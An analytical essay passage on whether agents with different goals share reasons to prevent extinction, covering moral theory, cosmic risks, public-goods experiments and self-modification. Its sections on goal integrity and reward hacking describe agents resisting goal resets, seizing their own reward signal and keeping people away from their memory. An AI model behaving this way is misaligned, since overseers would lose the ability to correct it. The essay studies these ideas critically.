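Agents might also come to share an aim by judging that extinction is bad no matter who goes extinct. Bostrom argues that many moral views support reducing existential risk.

The utilitarian case for reducing extinction risk depends on how many people could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ more people could live lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom quotes Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history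 near its beginning. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

Other views reach a similar conclusion without adding up future lives. The philosopher Robert Adams bases ethics partly on loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes justice, science, art and the lives of our grandchildren. Bostrom adds that extinction would frustrate many strong preferences, that most people would probably vote to prevent it after careful discussion, and that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. A religious believer might also expect God to be displeased if we destroyed his greatest creation.

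Most of these reasons depend on ties between human beings. A civilisation that doesn't share our ancestors or our God has no such ties to us. Adams, however, holds that we would owe the human project respect even if we were beings from another planet who had some understanding of it. If he is right, the Gardeners ought to care about the end of the Archivists. But if they are rational only in the thin sense, they could fully understand his view and still do nothing. The moral route therefore requires agents with moral motives as well as good judgement.

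### Views that dissent

Even humans don't fully agree. Bostrom mentions James Lenman, who argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct, as long as it isn't too soon.

On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but people who never come to exist don't lose anything. In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99% kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds 80 million deaths. If the 10¹⁶ possible people don't count, the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, as most people thought, which reverses Parfit's comparison. An extinction without early deaths, in which people stopped having children, might hardly matter.

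People with this view can still spend a lot to avoid sudden extinction, since Jones's estimates of what Americans would pay leave out future generations. Bostrom also notes that mature technology might let present people live for an extremely long time, so even people with a person-affecting view might have a huge future to protect. This dissent is therefore mainly about how much catastrophes matter and which ones matter most.

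Suffering-focused views may deny that survival is good, because they give special weight to preventing suffering and a surviving civilisation might spread suffering across many worlds. Suppose survival leads to a wonderful future with 95% probability and to an equally large, miserable one with 5%. If misery counts as much as happiness, survival has a high expected value. If misery counts twenty times as much, the 5% chance of misery slightly outweighs the 95% chance of happiness, and on this calculation alone an early and painless extinction would be better. Two people who agree on all the probabilities could therefore still disagree about whether survival is good, because they weigh misery differently.

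They may still be able to work together. Someone with a suffering-focused view doesn't have to favour extinction, and can instead try to make the miserable future less likely. Sotala and Gloor had this kind of overlap in mind. But working together to improve the future is a different project from preventing extinction.

### The reply from moral uncertainty

Bostrom replies to moral disagreement by pointing out that we may all be wrong. He imagines an event that reduces biodiversity and has no other effect that matters. If we are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it wouldn't be good, we have a reason to prevent the loss. Someone who might be wrong about extinction can reason similarly.

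This works for someone who thinks extinction may be neutral, like a person-affecting theorist with doubts, but not for someone who thinks extinction may be good, because then either preventing it or allowing it could be a mistake.

Bostrom also argues that if we are deeply uncertain about what is valuable, we should preserve and improve our ability to find out and to act on what we learn. He thinks this requires us to prevent any existential catastrophe. An extinct civilisation can't change its mind. Bostrom suggests that, ideally, humanity would acquire the means to end its own existence painlessly, in the unlikely event that long deliberation showed this to be best. He adds that having the means might help only if humanity first became wise enough not to use them by mistake.

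A suffering-focused critic can answer that an option is valuable only if somebody will use it well. The victims of a permanent dystopia may have no say in whether it continues, and its rulers may be happy with it. The argument from options therefore supports a future in which people stay free to reconsider much more strongly than it supports survival of any kind.

The argument also doesn't apply to the Counters, who are certain that they want digits. It is more promising for a civilisation that is uncertain about its goals. If the Archivists suspect that the Gardeners may have understood something important about forests, they have a reason to keep the Gardeners alive as well as themselves. Doubt about its own goals can therefore give an agent a reason to protect people who want something else, which the fear of death can't.

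### Would reflection bring agents together?

Perhaps agents would agree if they thought for long enough. If they didn't, even a small remaining disagreement could matter a great deal, according to the claim that values are fragile. On this view, if an agent optimises the future intensely for one set of values, the result will be nearly worthless by the standards of a slightly different set.

Values could be fragile even if very different minds would all reach the same values on reflection. Minds might also never quite agree, yet their differences might do little harm. The worst combination for the argument from vulnerability is fragile values with no convergence, because each agent would then expect to dislike any future that another agent controlled, and so would have more reason to fight for control. The example of the paperclip maximiser can make this combination look more likely than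 it is, because wanting only paperclips is much more than a slight departure from human values. Two agents with slightly different ideas of honesty might behave almost identically unless they pursued those ideas to extremes.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several reasons to doubt that reflection will produce agreement. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good largely because they serve many purposes. With better technology, people could pursue their ultimate goals more directly. Someone who cares only about pleasant experience might end up in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which would look like a poor life to someone who cares about satisfying preferences. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform, not reflection. The Mormon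 Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but we can't infer from this where they will be after a hundred miles.

The essay then discusses whether convergence depends on the nature of morality. If some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, agents are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But they might find the truth so alien that they ignore it or avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, there is no obvious reason for different agents to converge. Even two committed utilitarians would, to converge, have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

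These arguments concern agreement on the *best* future, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is a very narrow target. The argument from vulnerability only requires agents to agree on what to avoid, which is easier. The essay describes two hypothetical moral views, each with a list of improvements in order of priority. The lists match near the top, where both include curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but diverge further down. Avoiding extinction would be near the top of most people's lists, though a suffering-focused list might leave it out.

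People who agree that humanity should survive can still disagree about a lot. MacAskill has put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5–10% of what it could be. If that is roughly right, agreeing on survival leaves most of what is at stake unsettled.

Agents who disagree about what makes a good future might trade instead of trying to persuade each other. Forethought describes a bargain between a majority with common-sense values and a smaller group of utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach, and each group gets nearly everything it wants. Both would then have a reason to guard against any disaster that threatened the whole arrangement, even though neither had adopted the other's idea of a good future.

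## Cosmic risks

The argument from vulnerability looks strongest when the danger comes from nature. Nobody intends an asteroid impact, so preventing one thwarts almost nobody's plans, and a single stellar explosion could destroy several neighbouring civilisations at once. If agents with different goals ever cooperate, they should do so to prevent disasters like these. But even if they agree that a disaster would be terrible, they still have to settle who will provide the resources to prevent it.

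### How large are the natural dangers?

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly ten kilometres across hit what is now Mexico and probably killed off the dinosaurs. Smaller asteroids hit more often. Bostrom puts the rate for those at least a kilometre across at one impact every 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have since tracked about 95% of the asteroids of that size near Earth, and Ord puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. The estimate is now 24 times lower, without anyone having needed to deflect an asteroid.

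A supernova or gamma-ray burst many light years away could destroy much of a planet's ozone layer. One happens close enough to Earth to do this roughly every 250 to 500 million years.

Vacuum decay, the change in the physics of empty space that Bostrom mentions, would spread at nearly the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. Calculations based on known particles give our vacuum an expected lifetime of roughly 10¹³⁹ years, while the universe is 13.8 billion years old, or a little over 10¹⁰. The lifetime estimate is uncertain by dozens of powers of ten, and undiscovered particles could change it completely.

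Usable energy will also run out. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will make Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, and the longest-lived stars will burn out in roughly 100 trillion years. Nobody intends this danger and every agent loses when the energy is gone, but agents can still end up competing for what is left. No known technology can stop the decline, so they can only waste less, and the Counters can burn whatever energy the Gardeners save.

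Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones, using the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. The annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that rate the chance of surviving so long would be less than one in a million. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, a rate at which the chance would be about one in ten. The longer record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

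Nobody can observe their own species' extinction, so a long record of survival might be misleading. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to affect their bounds, which also fit the extinction rates of other mammals. They don't offer the same reassurance about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. A civilisation of machines also couldn't use the same figures unchanged, because it would be vulnerable to different events. A solar storm might ruin electronics without harming human bodies, and a dust cloud that ruins harvests might hardly matter to a machine that runs on nuclear power.

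### Who pays for the defence?

Suppose ten agents each value their own survival at 100 units. Each contribution to a common defence takes 3 units from the contributor and lowers everyone's risk of destruction by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 1 unit to each agent, so the group gains 10 units in total, but the contributor gets only 1 of them and ends up 2 units worse off. Agents that care only about their own survival will therefore contribute nothing, although each would be 7 units better off if all ten contributed.

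Economists call defence against cosmic risks a public good because it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, even when no one is malicious and everyone agrees about the danger.

Now suppose one of the ten agents values its survival at 500, perhaps because it expects a longer future. It gains 5 units from the same contribution, so it will contribute even if the other nine don't, and they will be protected too. But it will contribute less than is best for the group. If each further contribution lowers the risk by less than the one before, this agent stops when the next one would lower it by less than 0.6 percentage points. The group has 1,400 units at stake and would gain from any contribution that lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 points.

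Agents with a truly shared aim would not have this problem. If each of ten equal agents cared about the others' survival as much as its own, it would count all 10 units of benefit and contribute the 3 units required. Agents without a shared aim need some way to make each other contribute, such as a treaty with penalties.

### Dangers that need one agent, many or all

In the example, everyone's safety depends on the agents' total contribution. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasts this summation rule with a best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts, and a weakest-link rule, where only the smallest does, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.

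A common shield against radiation from an exploding star would probably follow the summation rule. Not every agent would have to take part, but enough of them would have to want the shield, and there would have to be some way to discourage the rest from free riding.

Deflecting an asteroid is closer to a best-shot problem. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. If a similar mission could one day save the planet, one capable government with enough at stake could fly it. The rest of the world wouldn't have to share its values or help, as long as nobody interfered.

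Hirshleifer finds that agents underprovide best-shot goods even more than they underprovide goods under the summation rule. One reason is that each capable agent may wait for another. Suppose an asteroid will certainly destroy everyone, any agent can deflect it by giving up 3 units, and each values its survival at 100. If they can't agree on who should act and all follow the same strategy, each must be indifferent in equilibrium between giving up 3 units and taking a 3% risk that nobody else acts. With two agents, each holds back 3% of the time, so the chance that both do is 0.09%. With ten agents, each holds back about 68% of the time, and the chance that all ten do is about 2%, so having more potential rescuers makes everyone less safe. A short conversation would solve the problem if the agents agreed on who should act.

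Refraining from a physics experiment that could set off vacuum decay follows the weakest-link rule, because a single civilisation that went ahead could undo the caution of all the others. If each of a hundred civilisations independently had a 99% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them would refrain would be only about 37%.

Yet Hirshleifer finds that free riding does much less harm under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own failure. He thinks this explains why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports experiments that strongly support his predictions, at least when players move one after another. Weakest-link dangers therefore require the widest agreement, but that agreement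 is the easiest to sustain once everyone wants the protection. Protection is hopeless if even one capable agent doesn't want to be safe, or doesn't believe that a dangerous experiment is dangerous.

### Experiments with a shared disaster

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people would pay to prevent a loss that threatened them all. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the group raised at least €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it raised less, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

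| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Player keeps after a fair share of €20 | Player expects to keep if nobody pays | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% are sensible, since players could expect to keep more money by accepting the risk than by paying to prevent the disaster. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because half of the groups fell short even though members of a successful group could expect to do far better than members of a group that gave up. At that risk the game resembles an assurance game, and a player who doubts that the others will contribute has little reason to keep paying.

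Players can build this trust by talking, if they know how much they need to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding.

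When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the number of chips required could be anything from 100 to 200, all ten groups failed, as did ten more that faced both kinds of uncertainty. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, about 166 chips on average instead of 152, but then bought only about half as many.

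The reason is much the same as in the example of the ten agents. Once a group has 100 chips, one more €1 chip lowers the risk of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays the buyer €0.05, so the buyer gets €0.20 for €1, while the group as a whole gets €2. If everyone knows the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips, the last chip saves its buyer the whole €15.

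In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) narrowed the range of uncertainty about the tipping point to find out when cooperation would return. With the same payoffs, contributing a €1 chip pays for itself only if that range is less than about 16 chips wide.

| Chips required | How far one more chip lowers the risk | Value to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
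|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 100 points, if the group is one short | €15.05 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 points | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 5 points | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 3.3 points | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 1 point | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when agents can see a threshold and have a great deal to lose by crossing it, though on these results they have to see the threshold very clearly.

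Agents might also learn where the threshold is as they get closer to it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play Milinski's game in dollars, with pledges and a 90% loss for groups that fell short. Nine of ten groups raised $120 when they knew this was the threshold, but only three of ten did when the threshold could be anything up to $240.

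Other groups got a warning halfway through. Telling them that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 hardly helped, since only four of ten groups raised $120. When groups were told a narrower range, $108 to $132, seven of ten raised $120, though with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range raised $132 ($22 per player), the amount needed to be completely safe.

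These results are encouraging about cooperation to deflect an asteroid that astronomers have already found, because once they know its mass and orbit, they can calculate how hard it must be pushed. Funding a search for undiscovered asteroids has no such threshold. Each extra telescope lowers the risk a little, so agents are more likely to leave the funding to one another. But a successful search can make cooperation easier by replacing a vague danger with a precise one, and it also shows that most of the asteroids will miss.

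People's behaviour in collective-risk games seems fairly stable over time. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, concluded from a 28-day game that collective risk promotes cooperation. Vriens and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the game after Covid-19 arrived. Every day they put players in new groups of six, gave each player 100 points and set each group a target of 300. Missing the target carried a 90% chance of loss for two weeks and a 60% chance for the other two. Contributions, success rates and views on how much people ought to give were similar to those before the pandemic.

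Machines may cooperate for other reasons. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave Milinski's game to five language models, with six copies of the same model in each group. Four models contributed roughly a fair share at every positive risk level, about as much at 10% as at 100%. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, which fear of loss can't explain. Three models mostly gave the right answer when asked which strategy earned more at a given risk, but kept contributing the same amount.

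If these models had been reasoning from their own vulnerability, they should have paid more when they had more to lose. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split may just be an obvious default. This default can be fragile. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always met the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the groups met it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round.

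Even when the danger is purely natural, competition among a few agents may eliminate those that contribute to everyone's protection. Whatever happens to the group, a player who contributes less expects to end up richer than one who contributes more, unless the disaster is certain to take everything. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy whoever earns more. In a population of six, this process favoured the lowest contributor, and at a 90% risk the groups it produced met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share if the risk was moderate or high.

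### Where the shared interest runs out

An agent can also protect itself by spreading out. Suppose natural disasters have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying any given settlement each century. If the disasters strike independently, an agent with two settlements has a one in a million chance of losing both in the same century, and an agent with three has a one in a billion chance of losing them all. But if some event also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying everything at once, adding settlements can't bring the total risk below that.

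Spreading out works well against asteroids, which endanger one planet at a time, and against stellar explosions if the settlements are far enough apart. It does nothing about the end of usable energy, and very little about vacuum decay. This is a problem for the argument from vulnerability, because cooperation can't do much about those remaining dangers either. Naudé cites an estimate that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 500,000 years, a tiny fraction of the usual time between nearby stellar explosions. A civilisation that learns to settle other systems may soon have little need of its neighbours' help against natural disasters, and its expansion may give those neighbours reasons to fear it.

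How much an agent gains from dispersal depends on what it wants. The Archivists need only one surviving copy of their songs, so if they had copies around a thousand stars, losing one would hardly matter to them. The Gardeners want as much forest as possible, so each destroyed planet is a loss to them however many others they have. They would keep spending resources to protect individual planets long after the Archivists had stopped.

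Agents with short horizons will find most cosmic risks too remote to matter. If a dangerous stellar explosion happens on average every 250 million years, an agent that cares only about the next century faces a risk of 1 in 2.5 million. If it would lose 100 units of value in the explosion, it would give up at most 0.00004 units to remove that risk. An agent that plans for the next billion years should expect about four such explosions.

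Agents can also value survival equally but disagree about the odds. The agent with 500 units at stake would stop contributing if it thought a contribution lowered the risk by only half a percentage point, because it would be giving up 3 units for an expected gain of 2.5. Under the summation rule, such doubts reduce the total contributed. In weakest-link cases they can be fatal, because the agent most confident of safety determines the outcome for everyone.

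Published estimates of the risk that an American particle collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, would cause a catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. An agent that values survival at 100 units and the results of such an experiment at 0.0001 units should run it only if the risk is below one in a million, so two agents with identical goals could make opposite choices if they relied on different estimates. Evidence can reduce this disagreement. Cosmic rays regularly collide at much higher energies than any collider can produce, apparently without harm, and every agent can check this whatever its goals are. If an experiment had no natural equivalent, agents would have only their theories to rely on.

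## Risks from an agent's own instability

Spreading across many stars does not protect an agent from faults it carries with it. If the Counters' copying software slowly replaces their interest in pi with an interest in some other number, every new settlement will have the same fault. An agent clearly has a reason to prevent this, but it is less clear why anyone else should care.

### Keeping the same goals

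If the Counters stop wanting digits of pi, they will compute fewer of them, so they have a reason to prevent changes to this final goal. Bostrom calls this reason "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. By a Counter's own standards, dying and leaving a successor with the same goal is a smaller loss than living on with a different one. The reason covers only final goals, since an agent should change its plans whenever it finds better ones. Even Gallow's Sia, whose desires are chosen at random, leans towards keeping them.

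An agent might still change its final goals on purpose, either to win others' trust, because others care what it wants, or because it wants to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Bostrom adds that an agent might delete part of its goals to save memory if that part will hardly ever affect a decision. By this standard, a value that matters only in rare emergencies is an obvious candidate for deletion. People also knowingly accept some changes to their goals, as when someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child once it arrives.

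### Improvement with a chance of error

Agents that alter themselves can also change their goals by accident. Bostrom warns that a digital mind copied from a human brain could easily have its goals corrupted during copying or later enhancement. He also expects many agents to want more intelligence, because better decisions would help them achieve their goals. These agents would have to weigh the gain in capability against the risk of corrupting their goals.

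Suppose each modification raises an agent's capability by 2% but has a 1% chance of permanently corrupting its goals. The agent achieves things in proportion to its capability until its goals are corrupted, after which it achieves nothing of value by its original standards.

| Modifications | Chance that goals are intact | Capability | Expected achievement | Expected worth to a cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
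| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 37% | 7.24 | 2.65 | 0.985 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 20,000 | 131 | 0.928 |

After 100 modifications the agent has probably lost its goals, but its expected achievement is about 2.65 times the starting level. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about expected achievement, will accept this and has no reason to stop there. After 500 modifications it is more than 99% likely to have lost its goals, but the small chance of keeping them and being 20,000 times as capable still makes the gamble worthwhile.

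The cautious agent in the last column considers four times the achievement only twice as good. For this agent every modification is a slight loss, so it should refuse even the first. The Archivists might refuse for the simpler reason that extra capability gains them little if their songs are already safe.

The risk-neutral agent should also refuse the modification if corruption would make it work against its old goals. If a corrupted agent would undo as much as a loyal one would achieve, one modification multiplies expected achievement by 1.02 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.9996, a slight loss.

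If the agent can detect nine out of ten corruptions and restore its earlier goals from a backup, the risk per modification falls to 0.1%. After 100 modifications, its goals have a 90% chance of being intact, and its expected achievement is about 6.6 times the starting level. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that artificial minds might reset themselves in this way to undo changes in their goals. But a corrupted agent has the same reason as any other agent to keep its current goals. It may therefore resist the reset, so the agent must not be able to interfere with whatever controls the backup.

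### Seizing the reward

In reward hacking, a learning system finds an unintended way to score well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* compares this to scientists publishing many papers with little substance when their university rewards them for the number they publish. A more capable agent could take control of the score itself, like a student who breaks into the school's computer and gives herself an A.

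Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that every superintelligence designed by people will eventually rewrite its own goals and stop acting, unless it starts an evolutionary process first. His example is a program that slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid. It loses a point for each move and gains 100 points for getting the tiles in order, so a puzzle that takes two moves is worth at most 98. If the program could rewrite its scoring rule to give infinity for any arrangement of tiles, it would score higher than it could by playing. It would then have no reason to move a tile or do anything else.

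Designers could try to protect the scoring rule, but Menezes argues that a superintelligence would, by definition, find a way around any protection a human could invent. He expects a desire to keep existing only in agents that evolution has shaped, because organisms that stop looking after themselves leave no descendants. He also concludes that better protection makes a designed machine more dangerous. The longer the machine takes to reach its scoring rule, the more likely it is to start an evolutionary process first, and the products of that process would put their own persistence above everything else.

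Menezes assumes that the program evaluates the rewriting by the new rule. By the old rule, rewriting uses a step and leaves the tiles out of order, which scores −1 instead of 98. A program whose goal is to put the tiles in order should therefore leave the rule alone, for the reason Bostrom gives. Only an agent whose goal is a high score, whatever the score measures, should rewrite the rule. Some machines may end up with that goal, especially if their designers train them on a score, but Menezes doesn't show that all of them will.

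An agent that wants a high number would not necessarily become inert either. Menezes's program stops because its new rule gives infinity in every situation, including those in which someone destroys the program. An agent that wants its reward to *stay* high for as long as possible has to keep its power on and keep other people away from its memory, so it would worry about asteroids as much as the Counters do.

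The claim about protection is also too strong. Menezes uses Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine could meet this definition and still be unable to break a good cipher. Protection also doesn't need to be perfect if the agent doesn't want to get past it.

Selection acts on designed agents as well as evolved ones, because people copy machines that work and throw away machines that stop. But this selection favours usefulness, which may or may not come with a desire to survive.

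### How a civilisation can lose its values

A civilisation can lose its values even if none of its members change theirs. Suppose 99% of the Gardeners spend part of their resources on forests, and their numbers grow by 1% a year. The other 1% care only about expansion, and their numbers grow by 2% a year. After about 470 years, the expanders are the majority.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Digital minds might change much faster because they could copy and modify themselves easily. In an extreme case that Assadi takes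 from Bostrom, they lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete.

Assadi discusses three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, or many powers could agree to restrain themselves. If defence were much easier than attack, a group could also ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had the ships to reach them. Assadi doesn't estimate how likely this future is, but he shows how to calculate a minimum probability. If each condition had a 50% chance of failing, given that the previous ones had failed, there would be a 12.5% chance that all three fail. Anyone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident that at least one condition will hold.

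Many practices that look like a competitive disadvantage survive today. Assadi suggests that technology may be changing too fast for selection to remove them, in which case the pressure could return when progress slows. He also mentions that groups losing ground could compete as hard as everyone else now and pursue their own values once they are safe. For example, the forest-loving Gardeners could expand at full speed for a thousand years and plant their trees afterwards, but they would have to trust their descendants to still want trees.

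### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Civil conflict can destroy a civilisation quickly. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

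In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every small group from committing a terrible crime. States also have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it.

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make one from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. In his optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed, people give up glass and electricity, and the police raid homes in search of forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions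 fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make another bomb.

Near-universal agreement may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Even if 99.9999% of people valued reducing catastrophic risk for its own sake, the remaining 8,000 could cause one, and they might be rational in the thin sense. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might cut the risk from technologies that let a few people devastate civilisation by only 5% or 10%. We don't know how many people it would take, and if one is enough, going from 8,000 to 4,000 would hardly make us safer.

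A civilisation could also destroy itself by accident. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954, American scientists predicted that another bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

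Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The only general protection he sees is far more effective policing within states and governance between them. He describes a world in which everyone wears a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, and computers check the recordings for signs of an attack. If this cost $140 per person per year, it would use less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such powers could do great harm, but says little about how.

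In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies that repression may enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Surveillance that stops 90% of 8,000 would-be destroyers leaves 800. But if living under it raises their number tenfold, to 80,000, then 8,000 will get through, as many as there were to begin with. The novel isn't evidence of how large the real effect is.

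Ćirković would also map how technologies depend on one another, so that people can identify the "black balls", technologies that would by default destroy civilization, and avoid developing them. The map might also help the "residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, find those technologies. The physicist Leo Szilard has a similar problem in Bostrom's story, because he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, and explaining it spreads the knowledge.

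### Who else has a reason to prevent a collapse?

A state's collapse can benefit a rival. In April 1917, Germany helped Lenin return to Russia from exile, hoping that a revolution would take Russia out of the First World War. His party seized power that November and soon made peace on terms that suited Germany. Germany had good instrumental reasons to destabilize another state, contrary to the argument from vulnerability.

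An agent's collapse usually harms its partners. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Cuba lost its main trading partner and source of aid, and its economy shrank by about a third within a few years. Cuba had strong reasons to want a stable Soviet Union but could do very little to stabilize it.

A collapse may also endanger everyone. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that five moderately skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. If a splinter group made one during a civil war, the government's foreign enemies would be in as much danger as its friends.

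A rival therefore has to weigh the likely gain from a collapse against the chance that the damage will spread. Suppose the Counters would gain territory worth 20 units from a civil war among the Gardeners, but would instead lose 300 units if a weapon escaped. If the chance of an escape is 5%, the Counters expect to gain 4 units. If it is 10%, they expect to lose 12 and should help to prevent the war. After 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in Russia and other former Soviet republics, although the Soviet Union had been its main rival. So internal stability is more likely to become a shared interest as weapons become more destructive and harder to contain.

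Bostrom suggests that a world government unsure of its own stability might choose not to develop weapons of mass destruction, because they could cause havoc if it dissolved.

### Stability and the freedom to correct mistakes

An agent could make itself very stable by refusing to change, but it would also keep its mistakes. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could safely stagnate because it would have no competitors to fall behind. Machines that enforced their makers' values and corrected every error in their own memories might preserve those values indefinitely, whether or not the values were good.

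In 1787, John Adams wrote that if American institutions set out wrong, they would "never be able to return, unless it be by accident". The constitution drafted that year protected slavery. Americans abolished slavery only after a civil war, so in this case the instability that threatened to destroy the country also helped to correct this early wrong.

Suppose a civilisation thinks there is a 70% chance that its present values are right. If it makes them permanent, it has a 70% chance of having the right values forever. If it stays open to change, it might have an 80% chance of correcting wrong values and a 10% chance of losing right ones, which gives it an 87% chance of having the right values in the end. But if the chance of losing right values is 40%, the total falls to 66%, and the civilisation should make its present values permanent. These chances may be very hard to estimate, because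 people whose values have become corrupted will usually think their values have improved.

The Counters have no doubts about their goal, so they don't have this problem. People are more like the uncertain civilisation because, as Bostrom observes, they often don't know precisely what their final goals are.

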